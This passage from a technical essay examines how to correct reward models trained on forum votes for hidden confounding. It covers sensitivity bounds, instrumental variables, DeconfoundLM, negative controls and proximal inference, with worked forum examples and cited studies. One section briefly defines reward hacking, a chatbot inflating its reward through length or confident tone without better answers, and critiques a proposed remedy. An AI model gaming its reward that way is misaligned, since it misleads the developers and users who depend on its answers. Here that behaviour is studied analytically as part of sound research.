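These findings held. So did a smaller penalty on warm, sociable language, and that penalty grew when the auditors added the controls. The apparent effects of certainty, hedging and specific detail did not hold. They vanished among direct replies, and their $\delta$ was below 1. A penalty on comments by the original poster was also no longer significant among direct replies. The penalty on positive emotion weakened, with its estimate moving from 0.80 to 0.96. The auditors reported no bound for it because the linear model that the method requires gave the opposite sign.

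The large values of $\delta$ are less impressive because the auditors followed a convention that sets $R_{\max}$ at 1.3 times $R_1$, here 0.169. Under that limit, hidden factors could add only 0.039 to the explained share, while the controls had added 0.105. If hidden factors could add as much as the controls did, $\delta$ would fall to about 1.0 for formality and 2.2 for personal experience. A hidden factor such as directness could plausibly matter that much, since the tool exists to answer questions.

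The controls are also an odd benchmark for hidden bias. A comment's score comes after its wording and partly results from it, so if a coefficient changes when the auditors control for score, the change may reflect how formality has its effect rather than how much confounding there is. The auditors acknowledge that such controls can introduce bias, and they call their results observational. They report no $\delta$ for the finding about score itself, so that finding rests on the repeated analysis alone.

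### Choosing the limit

Critics of sensitivity analysis object that the limit on hidden bias is a matter of judgement. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes policymakers choosing this limit, $\Lambda$, from their prior beliefs. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) criticises the need for domain expertise and instead fits models with different hidden confounders to the same data, but choosing those models also requires judgement.

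I think the objection counts against reporting one range as if it were the answer, but not against the method. An analyst who ignores hidden bias has also chosen a limit, $\Lambda = 1$, which is the least believable value for a forum. Finding the breaking point doesn't require choosing a limit. The analyst can calculate from the data and the model that a factor of 1.37 would overturn this reward, and a reader who knows the forum can judge whether a factor of 1.37 is likely. Similarly, Ding and VanderWeele need no further assumptions to calculate how strong a confounder must be to explain a result, only to say how strong it actually is.

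To inform that judgement, analysts often drop a measured variable and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone study, dropping any variable except strong predictors such as age multiplied the odds by between about 0.8 and 1.2. Kallus and Zhou therefore suggest considering limits up to 1.2 if one believes that no missing variable is as informative as age. In their calculations, a policy trained with a limit of 1.14 remained safe across that range, while one trained with a limit of 1.05 could do harm.

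Such benchmarks can badly mislead when the data is a forum dump. Suppose the invented forum's scrape kept the day of posting, which is unrelated to style. Dropping it leaves the odds unchanged, a factor of 1, so confounding looks negligible, yet the missing thread type needs a factor of 4. Archives keep the variables that were easy to store, and the strength of those variables is a poor guide to the strength of the missing ones. A better benchmark would come from a similar forum whose records include thread type, or from people who know how members found their threads.

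Measuring more variables can even increase the required limit, $\Lambda$. In the weighting example, weighting by the guess of a program that identifies thread type with 90% accuracy removes about half of the bias. Among the answers the program places in expert threads, the odds of technical style are 2.8 to 1. But for the few that really come from casual threads, the odds are 1 to 4, so $\Lambda$ must now be 11.4 instead of 4. The marginal sensitivity model has to cover the most extreme case, however rare. Kallus and Zhou offer a variant that also limits the average change in the weights. It suits cases where most weights are nearly right and a few are badly wrong, but it requires a second judgement about how common the exceptions are.

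A reward model is harder to analyze because it scores texts on many features at once, and each can have its own confounder. For example, thread type may confound the reward for jargon, while time of posting confounds the reward for length. Large surveys have the same problem, and *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* prescribes a separate E-value for every association it reports. A neural reward model has no such list of associations, and dividing texts into finer kinds weakens the bounds. When each kind is a small share of the corpus, the largest permitted weight can be almost $\Lambda^2$ times the smallest, and the simple range for the gap between two kinds widens from $\pm 2\ln\Lambda$ to nearly $\pm 4\ln\Lambda$. The sign of a gap of 0.57 would then become uncertain at a $\Lambda$ of about 1.15.

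Kallus and Zhou's rule avoids some of this, because it needs bounds only on the difference between two whole policies. A developer can compare the new chatbot with the old one under a single limit on the weights, instead of one for each feature. But that limit must be large enough for the worst-confounded feature. Separate breaking points for features that developers already worry about, such as length, jargon and confident tone, would still show which part of the reward is most fragile.

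## Instrumental variables: borrowing accidental variation

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes what people write, or which readers see it, for reasons unrelated to how well the text would do. With an instrument, researchers can sometimes replace the range from a sensitivity analysis with a single estimate, without measuring the confounder. Economists have used distance to the nearest college as an instrument. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend one. If it affects earnings in no other way, an earnings gap between people who grew up near a college and those who grew up far from one must come from education.

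### Dividing one difference by another

Suppose the invented forum tries a new answer template with a space for a source, and shows it to half of its writers, chosen by account number. Without the template, 30% of answers cite a source and readers upvote 50% of answers. With it, 50% cite a source and readers upvote 52%. If the template affects upvotes only by prompting people to add sources, the extra 2 upvoted answers per 100 came from the 20 that gained a source. A source therefore raises an answer's chance of being upvoted by 2/20, or 10 percentage points.

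To derive this in general, let $Z$ be 1 for writers who see the template, $X$ be 1 for answers with a source and $Y$ be 1 for answers with an upvote. Suppose a source adds $\tau$ to an answer's chance of an upvote, and let $U$ be the chance the answer would have without one, so that $E[Y]=E[U]+\tau E[X]$ in each half of the forum. Subtracting one half from the other gives

$$\Delta Y = \tau\,\Delta X + \Delta U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X} = \tau + \frac{\Delta U}{\Delta X}.$$

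The left-hand ratio is the instrumental-variable estimate. It equals $\tau$ under three conditions:

- Relevance: the instrument changes the cause under study, so that $\Delta X$ is not zero.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through that cause.
- Exchangeability: the instrument and the outcome share no causes.

The last two conditions together make $\Delta U$ zero. The confounders in $U$, such as the writer's skill, can be of any strength, provided they are equally common in both halves.

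An analyst can check relevance by counting sources. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* points out that the data cannot verify the other two conditions, so the analyst has to argue for them. Small violations matter because dividing by $\Delta X$ magnifies them. If the template also makes answers tidier, and tidiness adds one percentage point to the upvote rate, the resulting error is $\Delta U/\Delta X = 0.01/0.20 = 0.05$, or half of the 10-point estimate.

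Choosing writers by account number protects exchangeability. If the forum had switched everyone to the template on the same day, the estimate would also include the effects of any other change around that date. Even instruments that look random can violate exchangeability. In Mendelian randomisation, epidemiologists use inherited genes as instruments for traits such as body weight. Huang, Robinson and Locatello (2026), in *Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning*, note that these genes are often related to unobserved confounders, because ancestry groups differ in both genes and circumstances and because people tend to choose partners like themselves.

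### The answers that moved

The template estimate applies only to the answers that gained a source because of the template. Here is one set of writers that would produce the forum's figures.

| Writers | Share | Upvoted without template | Upvoted with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cite a source | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Cite one only with the template | 20% | 45% | 55% |
| Never cite a source | 50% | 40% | 40% |
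| All | 100% | 50% | 52% |

Across both halves of the forum, readers upvote 66% of sourced answers and 41% of unsourced ones. Most of that 25-point gap comes from differences between the writers. Using the instrument gives the correct estimate of the effect of sourcing for the middle group, which is 10 points.

The data contain no comparison for the other two groups. Writers who always cite might do equally well without sources, and those who never cite might choose bad sources. If we assume nothing about the missing outcomes, the average effect of a source over all writers could be anywhere from −27 to +53 points. A developer who wants a chatbot to cite sources everywhere needs this average, so the 10-point estimate is useful only if the middle group resembles the rest.

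The calculation also assumes that nobody drops a source because of the template. Suppose the template leads 25% of writers to add a source but annoys another 5% into dropping one. If a source adds 10 points for the first group and 30 for the second, upvotes rise by an average of 0.25 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 1 point. The ratio is then 1/0.20 = 5 points, which is smaller than the effect on either group.

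### Weak instruments

The template changes only a fifth of the answers, so its effect on votes is hard to detect. To estimate the value of a source to within 5 points either way (a 95% margin), the forum would need about 20,000 answers in each half, compared with 800 if it could assign sources directly at random. The required number is proportional to the inverse square of the change in sourcing, so here it is $1/0.20^2 = 25$ times as large.

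If the template raised sourcing only from 30% to 32%, the number of answers needed would increase by another factor of 100. Failures of exclusion would also bias the estimate far more, since a one-point direct effect of the template on the outcome would add $0.01/0.02$, or 50 points.

Less obviously, a weak instrument also biases the estimate towards the naive 25 points. In a small sample, much of the difference in sourcing between the halves arises by chance, because one half happens to contain more of the people who always cite, and those people also write better-liked answers. This bias can be a problem even when the difference in sourcing is statistically significant. With 5,000 answers in each half, a rise from 30% to 32% is about 2.2 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. By a common rule of thumb, the square of that figure should exceed 10, but here it is under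 5.

### One instrument and many features

A reward model scores whole texts, and anything that changes one feature of a text usually changes others. In *Cleaning Up Confounding*, Graf-Vlachy and Wagner (2024) introduce instruments to software engineers by asking how polite a bug report should be. People who write politely may also describe the bug more carefully, and a nudge towards politeness might also make reports longer.

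Suppose the forum's template also lengthens the average answer by 30 words. With $s$ the value of a source and $l$ the value of an extra word, both in percentage points,

$$0.20\,s + 30\,l = 2.$$

If length is worth nothing, a source is worth 10 points. If each word is worth 0.05 points, length accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points and a source is worth only 2.5. A single equation cannot determine both values. A second template that raised sourcing by 10 percentage points, length by 60 words and upvotes by 3.25 points would determine them, because $0.10\,s + 60\,l = 3.25$ holds only for the second pair of values. But a second template that changed sourcing and length in the same two-to-three proportion would not help separate them.

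In general, an analyst needs at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments must move the features in different combinations. An embedding describes a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no forum has had that many usable sources of accidental variation. Instruments are therefore better suited to estimating a few influences outside the text, such as an author's badges or an answer's position on the page. The estimates show how much of a vote total came from those influences, but not which texts people prefer.

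### Voter biases on Stack Exchange

*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* estimates three such influences from the public archive of Stack Exchange as of September 2017. The data cover 210,338 answers about English usage, 529,214 from the computing site Superuser and 1,160,697 about mathematics. The paper uses two-stage least squares, a regression version of the ratio. The first regression predicts the exposure from the instruments and control variables, and the second relates votes to the predicted exposure instead of the actual exposure.

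To measure reputation bias, the team recorded the answerer's reputation score and badge counts just before each answer. Ability is the hidden confounder, since more able people earn both more reputation and more votes. The team first considered using how much a person had written and for how long as instruments, but rejected them because practice may improve ability. It instead used the popularity of the questions the person had answered before, measured by views, favourites, scores, comments and number of answers. Popular questions bring an answerer more voters and so more reputation. The team argued that, after adjusting for the current question's popularity, the popularity of earlier questions should affect the current answer's votes only through reputation.

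The table shows the estimated effect of gold badges on the mathematics site. Both the badge count and the answer's score are on a logarithmic scale.

| Popularity measure used as instrument | Ordinary regression | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 0.122 | 0.262 |
| Favourites | 0.105 | 0.218 |
| Question score | 0.100 | 0.206 |
| Comments | 0.089 | 0.157 |
| Number of answers | 0.094 | 0.165 |
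| All five together | 0.113 | 0.179 |

Using all five instruments, the team estimated that a first gold badge raises a typical answer's score from 4 to about 4.7, compared with 4.4 under ordinary regression. Across the three sites, the team reported instrument estimates for gold badges that were 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as those from ordinary regression. Silver and bronze badges had smaller effects, and for the reputation score the two methods roughly agreed. The team concluded that voters attach the most prestige to the rarest badges.

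That conclusion doesn't follow from these estimates. The team fitted a separate model for each kind of badge, using the same instruments each time. With a single instrument, every estimate has the same numerator, the association between past questions' popularity and the current answer's score. Only the denominator, which measures how strongly the badge count responds to that popularity, differs by badge. On the mathematics site, with views as the instrument and no controls, the estimates are 0.234 for gold badges and 0.104 for silver. This means only that the silver count responds 2.25 times as strongly as the gold count. The rarest badge gets the largest coefficient because its count responds least, regardless of how much voters value it.

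The models also violate exclusion if more than one signal matters. Answering popular questions brings gold, silver and bronze badges and a higher reputation score, all of which readers can see, yet the gold-badge model attributes the whole effect to gold. This may explain an otherwise odd result. If able people earn more badges and more votes, ordinary regression should overstate the effect of badges, but the instruments make it larger. (Studies of schooling have a similar puzzle, with instruments typically putting the return to education 20% to 40% above ordinary regression.)

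There are two further reasons to doubt the instruments. First, their estimates range from 0.157 to 0.262, with margins of error of about 0.003 at most, so they differ by far more than chance would explain. Either some of the instruments are invalid, or they affect different people's reputations and the effect of reputation varies between people. Second, the view count is a total over every question a person has answered, so it grows with the number of answers, which the team had rejected as an instrument. Using the average views per question would have avoided this problem.

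The team used one model with two instruments to separate the influence of early votes from that of position. The exposures were each answer's votes and position at the time when the question's answers had received 5% of their eventual votes, and the outcome was the votes that came later. The hidden confounder was the answer's quality. The instruments were the delay between question and answer and the order in which answers arrived. The team rejected activity on the question as an instrument because a popular question attracts votes both early and late, and it rejected the day and hour of posting because they could affect later votes directly. It also controlled for the answerer's reputation as a rough measure of expertise.

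| Site | Early votes, ordinary | Early votes, instrument | Position, ordinary | Position, instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Mathematics | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Superuser | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

The team interprets a positive coefficient for position to mean that answers nearer the top have an advantage. Ordinary regression overstates the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A downward correction is expected, because good answers attract both early and late votes. The experiments with random upvotes confirm that herding exists. When the team raised the cut-off from 5% to 30% of the votes, all the instrumental-variable estimates shrank. On the English site, for example, the estimate for early votes fell from 0.442 to 0.289.

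The argument for these instruments also has gaps. Someone who answers late can read the earlier answers and may write only when they have something to add, so the delay can be related to quality. If the analysis includes answers that arrive after the cut-off, exclusion fails outright, because those answers have less time to collect later votes. With two instruments for two exposures, there is no spare instrument that could reveal such a problem by producing a conflicting estimate. The estimate for early votes is probably closer to the truth than the ordinary one, but a developer shouldn't subtract it from vote totals as if it were exact.

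### Other accidents on a forum

Almost every archive records posting time, but it can't serve as an instrument for text features either, because it affects votes directly. People with different jobs also write at different hours and in different styles.

A change in a site's ranking rule is more promising. If a forum switches its default order from most votes to newest first, recent answers move up the page without having improved. The date of the switch can then serve as an instrument for position. Other changes may coincide with the switch, so the argument is stronger if some communities kept the old order and can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. To measure the effect of position this way, an analyst would still need to know where each answer stood before and after the switch.

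Outages can change the text itself. If the forum's formula editor breaks for a day, answers written that day will contain fewer formulas. But authors who need formulas may wait until it works again, which changes who is writing. A freeCodeCamp tutorial uses a similar idea to compare chatbots when a router sends hard queries to the better one. Once the better model reaches its usage limit, further queries go to the cheaper model regardless of content. The tutorial treats these diversions as random, but the model reaches its limit when traffic is heavy, and people who write at busy times may ask different questions. If the analyst compared only queries that arrived within minutes of each other, the diversions would be closer to random.

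Differences in leniency between moderators can help with deleted text. This design comes from studies of courts, where cases reach strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. On a forum, an analyst would measure each moderator's leniency by the share of posts the moderator kept, leaving out the post under study.

In the earlier example, half of the rude answers are useful, and readers upvote exactly those. Suppose a strict and a lenient moderator each handle 500 rude answers, and a log records the number of removals.

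| Moderator | Kept | Useful among kept | Possible useful share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 250 (83%) | 50% to 90% |
| Lenient | 450 | 250 (56%) | 50% to 60% |

Each range runs from the case where all the deleted answers are useless to the case where all are useful. If chance decided who handled which answer, the lenient moderator's range applies to the strict one's answers too. The analyst can also extrapolate from the 150 additional answers that the lenient moderator kept, none of which was useful. If the 50 answers that the lenient moderator deleted were also useless, half of all rude answers are useful, which is the true figure.

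The extrapolation requires the lenient moderator to keep everything the strict one would, which fails if they are strict about different topics. The narrower range doesn't need that condition, but it does require cases to be assigned to moderators at random, and many moderators choose what to review. Strict moderators may also lock threads or warn members, which can affect votes on the remaining answers. Public archives rarely show who handled a post, and they almost never show who decided to leave one alone.

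*IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models can help find instruments, starting with well-established ones from the literature. A long list of suggestions would be useful, but defending any of them for a forum requires knowing how that forum worked, and we know little about that when the process that produced the text is unknown.

### DeconfoundLM

Loghmani proposed DeconfoundLM in the study that included the "Happy Monday!" experiment. The method uses an instrument to estimate how much a confounder adds to the outcome, subtracts that amount from every score, and trains the reward model on what is left.

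The invented forum shows why estimating that amount takes care. Expert readers add 40 points to the upvote rate of every answer in an expert thread. Subtracting those points leaves technical answers at 62 − 0.8 × 40 = 30% and plain ones at 48 − 0.2 × 40 = 40%, which is the correct 10-point gap. But an analyst who just compares the two kinds of thread finds upvote rates of 72% in expert threads and 38% in the others, a difference of 34 points, because expert threads contain more of the less popular technical answers. Subtracting 34 instead of 40 leaves a gap of 6.4 points. The analyst could recover the 40 with an instrument that moved answers between audiences without changing their style, such as a fault that filed some finished threads in the wrong section.

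Loghmani tested the method on real sports headlines with invented outcomes. The quality of a headline $T$ is its sentiment $s(T)$, as scored by a separate program, with higher scores for more positive headlines. The outcome $y$, which stands for something like clicks, also depends on the popularity $p$ of the topic:

$$y = s(T) + 0.1\,p + \text{noise}.$$

In the first scenario, popularity is noise plus 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the headline mentions a team from the West Coast, the central region or the East Coast. The second, "entangled" scenario adds $-10.5\,s(T)$ to popularity, to represent sad events drawing a larger audience. Substituting this into the outcome gives sentiment a total coefficient of $1 - 0.1 \times 10.5 = -0.05$. Training a reward model on the raw outcome therefore pushes it slightly toward scoring negative headlines higher, although sentiment's direct effect is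 +1.

The table shows the average sentiment of the headlines that small language models wrote for 3,000 new articles after training on each signal.

| Training signal | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity entangled with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of existing headlines only | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Raw outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Outcome, with popularity added to the text input | 0.802 | 0.494 |
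| Outcome, with popularity added to the last layer | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| True sentiment | 0.917 | 0.917 |

In the entangled scenario, DeconfoundLM closes most of the gap between the raw outcome and the true reward, and noise accounts for about half of the remaining gap. It also reduces the false incentive to mention popular teams, naming East Coast teams in 490 of the 3,000 headlines, compared with 1,119 for the model trained on the raw outcome. The abstract of a later version by Loghmani reports a score more than 16% higher than those of ODIN and other methods. ODIN assumes that a confounder such as length does not affect the true reward and separates it out entirely.

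Loghmani doesn't name the instrument, but the only clear candidate in the equations is the team's region. Region changes popularity and affects the outcome only through popularity, so relevance and exclusion hold by construction. Exchangeability is less certain, because the headlines and their sentiment are real, so sentiment could vary by region. If sentiment fell by 0.05 with each step up the regional scale, the estimated effect of popularity would be 0.067 instead of 0.1, and the corrected reward would rise by 0.66 per unit of sentiment instead of 1, which still has the right sign. On a real news site, exclusion would be doubtful too, because fans may click on a headline because it names their team.

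The models that received popularity as an input failed even though their inputs in principle contained enough information. For headlines of equal popularity, the expected outcome rises by exactly 1 per unit of sentiment. But popularity is largely sentiment with the sign reversed. If sentiment has a standard deviation of 0.3, its correlation with popularity is about −0.9, and its standard deviation among equally popular headlines is only about 0.12. That is still enough variation for a linear regression on the 10,000 training articles to estimate the effect of sentiment within a few hundredths, so the problem is probably the training. The reward models trained for a single pass, and a network can learn to use one large number much faster than it learns to recognise sentiment in text.

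The reported correlations between predicted reward and sentiment, −0.31 and −0.36, also make these models look worse than they are. Even a perfect prediction of the outcome would correlate slightly negatively with sentiment, because the outcome includes the contribution of popularity. The test headlines are better evidence that the models failed.

Popularity may not be a confounder in this simulation, because the formula computes it from the headline's own sentiment. Read literally, the formula makes popularity a consequence of the headline. A more cheerful headline would then shrink the audience, its total effect on clicks would be −0.05, and the raw outcome would be the right training signal. The test headlines would average an outcome of about 0.12 for the model trained on the raw outcome and 0.04 for DeconfoundLM. Loghmani's explanation supports the other reading, in which a sad event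 causes both the gloomy headline and the large audience, so rewriting the headline leaves the audience unchanged. Both readings produce the same data, and measuring success by sentiment assumes the second.

Developers face the same choice with forum data. If an answer has many views because its question was popular, subtracting the effect of views removes a confounder. If it has many views because people liked and shared it, the subtraction removes part of what the reward should measure. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the view count alone.

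DeconfoundLM also requires a record of the confounder for every text, since it subtracts that confounder's contribution from each score. It therefore can't correct scores in a scrape that has lost its thread labels. Instruments are valued for coping with unrecorded confounders, but here the instrument only lets the developer estimate the effect of popularity before modelling the text. Loghmani assumes that no unmeasured influence remains once the text and the recorded variables are known. Under that assumption, a regression that modelled the text correctly would need no instrument.

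The method also assumes that the confounder's contribution adds to the text's. In the invented forum, this holds for upvote rates but not for upvote counts, because an answer with four times as many readers gets four times as many upvotes. Taking logarithms of the counts would turn that factor into an additive term.

### A proposal against reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot raises its reward without writing better answers, for example by making them longer or more confident. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes instruments as a remedy. Its example is a set of randomly assigned response templates that constrain an answer's format independently of its content. With $Z$ the template, $D$ the response and $Y$ the true preference, the proposed estimate is

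$$\hat\tau = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)},$$

which is the same ratio as before, written with covariances. The proposal requires the template to affect preference only through the quality of the response, not through surface features.

A template that constrains format instead changes surface features and, if it works as described, leaves the content alone. If $D$ measures content quality, the denominator is close to zero. If readers also react to format, the numerator is not close to zero, so the ratio can take almost any value. The formula also requires measurements of response quality and true preference, and reward hacking is possible because we lack those measurements.

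The accompanying causal diagram doesn't support the estimate either. Its arrows run from the response to surface features and then to the reward model's score, while true preference depends only on an unobserved factor. Changing the response therefore doesn't affect true preference in this diagram, so there is no effect to estimate with the instrument.

The paper's simulation tests a different method. User engagement affects both an answer's quality and its length, the true preference depends only on quality, and the reward model receives length and an imperfect measure of quality. Ordinary regression gives length a false weight of about 0.53. The method being tested removes whatever length predicts from both the quality measure and the preference, then regresses what is left of the preference on what is left of the quality measure. The resulting reward gives length a weight of about zero.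 But in a linear setting like this one, the quality measure gets exactly the same weight as in the ordinary regression. Length loses its influence because the final reward leaves it out, and a developer who had decided that length shouldn't count could do that without any causal method.

Random templates would make a good instrument for a different quantity, the effect of format itself. If a chatbot randomly used bullet points in half of its answers, the difference in ratings would show how much raters like bullet points for their own sake. A developer could then subtract that amount from the scores, as DeconfoundLM does. This requires a live system and new ratings, which an old archive doesn't provide.

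## Negative controls and proxies for an unseen confounder

Good instruments are rare because an instrument must be unrelated to the hidden confounder. An archive is more likely to contain variables that the confounder influences. An analyst can often detect confounding with one such variable, and can sometimes remove it with two.

A negative control repeats an analysis after replacing the votes with an outcome that the text can't have caused, or the text with an exposure that can't have affected the votes. Any association that remains must come from bias. *Causal inference with observational data* gives an example of each. Smoking is associated with suicide, but it is associated just as strongly with homicide, which it can't plausibly cause. To check whether a mother's smoking in pregnancy slows fetal growth, researchers have looked at the father's smoking, which should have almost no biological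 effect but comes with similar family circumstances. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) adds that the control must share the sources of bias of the variable it replaces.

### Deaths before the flu season

The standard example is flu vaccination in older people. In many studies, vaccinated older people had appeared to die far less often than unvaccinated ones. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and compared the two groups both during and outside the flu season.

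| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

A flu vaccine can't prevent flu deaths when no flu is circulating, so the 61% lower risk before the season means that healthier people were getting vaccinated. The study concluded that this bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the season. This doesn't show that the vaccine was useless. Dividing the relative risk during the season (0.56) by the one before it (0.39) gives 1.44, which would imply that the vaccine raised deaths by 44%. More likely, the bias fades over the year, so this division doesn't correct for it properly.

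Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same in Manitoba, Canada, where regression and propensity matching both increased the apparent benefit before the season, when the vaccine could not have had one. Without this control, an analyst could easily have assumed the adjusted estimates were better.

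### A question's score before the answer

On a forum, the score that a question had before the answer appeared can play the part of the deaths before flu season. Suppose that half of the questions in the invented forum's expert threads had an upvote before anyone answered, compared with 30% in casual threads. An analyst without thread labels would find that 46% of technical answers follow an upvoted question, but only 34% of plain ones. No answer can affect votes cast before it existed, so the 12-point gap exposes the confounding. If the labels were available, the gap would vanish within each thread type. (Loghmani's observation that question scores follow the same weekly pattern as answer scores was an informal check of this kind.)

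The same control can test an instrument. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* proposes checking whether the instrument is associated with outcomes recorded before the exposure. An association would suggest that the instrument and the outcome share causes.

For a control exposure, the analyst could use the style of an answer that the same author posted earlier, in a thread these voters never opened. A later answer is less safe because its style may be a result of the votes, which influence what people write next.

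Subtracting the 12 points from technical style's false lead of 14 would remove the bias only if the confounder, thread type, shifted upvote rates for answers and questions by the same amount. It shifts answers' rates by 40 points and questions' by only 20, so subtraction leaves +2, which still has the wrong sign.

### When the control is clean

The reward could still be confounded even if the analyst had found no gap. Bots and colleagues list several reasons a negative control can fail to reveal confounding: there is too little data, two biases cancel, or the control misses one of the confounders. For example, a famous author's name can attract votes to an answer, but it can't have attracted votes to the question beforehand, so this control would never detect its effect.

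A common mistake is to treat an inconclusive result from a small sample as evidence against confounding. With 100 answers instead of 1,000, the margin of error on the 12-point gap would be about 19 points, and the gap would be dismissed as noise. *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish vaccine study, used hospital admissions outside the flu season as its control and considered remaining confounding unlikely whenever the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio included 1. A small study passes that test more easily than a large one because its intervals are wider. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and check whether the interval excludes it.

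Controls can also indicate confounding where there is none. If technical writers pick popular questions but popularity doesn't affect the share of readers who upvote an answer, the control shows a gap even though the reward is sound. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) make this point in *Negative controls* and argue that controls can also miss confounding. The value of a control therefore depends largely on the case that it shares a source of bias with the estimate being checked, but a review cited by Bots and colleagues found that only 4.3% of 184 papers using negative controls had explained theirs.

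### Two imperfect proxies

Proximal inference uses a second variable to work out how much larger the confounder's effect on the main outcome is than its effect on the control. Let $W$ be 1 if the question had an early upvote, and let $Z$ be 1 if the author's previous answer, which these voters haven't seen, contained a formula. Suppose this holds for 80% of the answers in expert threads and 20% of those in casual ones, regardless of the current answer's style. Both variables are proxies, or imperfect measurements, of the missing thread type. The analyst sees only this:

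| Style | Formula in previous answer | Answers | Upvoted | Question upvoted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Yes | 340 | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| Technical | No | 160 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Plain | Yes | 160 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Plain | No | 340 | 42.4% | 31.2% |

Like weighting by an imperfect guess, adjusting for $Z$ as though it were the thread type removes only part of the confounding, because each level of $Z$ still mixes the two audiences. Technical style's lead falls from 14 points to 7.6, and adding $W$ as another ordinary control lowers it only to 7.1.

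The proximal calculation uses the proxies differently. Among technical answers, those with an earlier formula get 17.6 points more upvotes than those without, and their questions had 8.8 points more early upvotes. By assumption, both differences arise only because the two rows contain different mixtures of threads, so each point of difference in early question votes corresponds to two points in answer votes. The 12-point gap in the control therefore corresponds to 24 points of confounding, and the true effect is 14 − 24 = −10 points.

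Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved a general version, which doesn't require the confounder to add the same amount for every style. One looks for a "bridge" $h(x,w)$ that turns the control into the outcome:

$$E[Y\mid x,z]=\sum_w h(x,w)\,P(w\mid x,z), \qquad E[Y(x)]=\sum_w h(x,w)\,P(w).$$

For technical style, the equation on the left becomes two equations, one for each value of $z$. Their solution is $h = 1.7$ when the question had an early upvote and $-0.3$ when it had none. Averaging these values over all questions, 40% of which had an early upvote, gives 0.4 × 1.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%, the correct approval rate, even though the values themselves are not probabilities. For plain style the values are 1.8 and −0.2, which average to 60%, and neither calculation requires the analyst to know how accurate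 either proxy is.

This makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the estimate of −10 has a margin of error of about 23 points, compared with 7 if the thread labels were available. Matching that precision without the labels would take roughly ten times as many answers.

### The conditions

In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) ask the analyst to sort the recorded variables by role. The proxy $Z$ may influence the text, but its only other connection to the votes must be through the hidden confounder. The proxy $W$ may influence the votes, but its only connection to the text must be through the confounder. $Z$ and $W$ must also be unrelated to each other once the confounder is fixed.

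Both proxies must carry enough information about the confounder. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many levels as the confounder. Two yes-or-no proxies can therefore handle a forum with expert and casual threads, but generally not one with three audiences. Miao and colleagues point out that analysts can check this condition by testing whether the two proxies are associated among answers of the same style. The other conditions cannot be tested because they involve the unseen confounder.

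Positivity is still necessary, and *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) requires it within every hidden group. But some variables that fail as instruments become usable. If the forum had let writers choose the source template, skilled writers might have chosen it more often, which would rule it out as an instrument. According to Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, a variable like this can still serve as $Z$.

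### Reading the proxies from text

Few datasets have two columns that meet these conditions. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, therefore have language models produce the proxies from written records. Their example compares clot-busting with blood-thinning drugs after a stroke. An irregular heart rhythm may affect both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery, but the tables of patient data omit it, and the analyst has no confirmed diagnoses with which to train a classifier. The procedure has five steps:

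1. Keep only text written before the treatment.
2. For each patient, pick two separate texts, such as a nursing note and a heart ultrasound report.
3. Ask one language model whether the first text makes the condition likely, and a different model about the second. The models work zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples, and their yes-or-no answers are $Z$ and $W$.
4. Calculate the odds ratio between $Z$ and $W$ among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Stop unless its 95% interval lies above 1 and below a chosen limit.
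5. Predict $W$ from the treatment, $Z$ and the recorded characteristics, then regress the outcome on the treatment, the predicted $W$ and the same characteristics. The treatment's coefficient is the estimated effect.

An odds ratio near 1 in step 4 suggests that at least one model detected nothing, while a very high one suggests that the proxies share something besides the confounder. Chen and colleagues set the upper limit at 2.

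The first test of the procedure used simulated data with a true effect of 1.3. Conditions were favourable because the "texts" were sets of numbers and one of the two classifiers had been trained on the true confounder.

| Classifiers | Texts | Odds ratio between proxies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 |
| Two | Two | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 |
| One | Same text twice | about $10^{16}$ | 1.430 |
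| Two | Same text twice | 7.9 to 8.4 | 1.407 |

The confidence intervals contained the true effect when the proxies came from two texts but not when they came from one. Ignoring the confounder would give an error of about 0.16, based on the formulas that generated the data. Reading both proxies from the same text therefore removed only about a fifth to a third of the bias.

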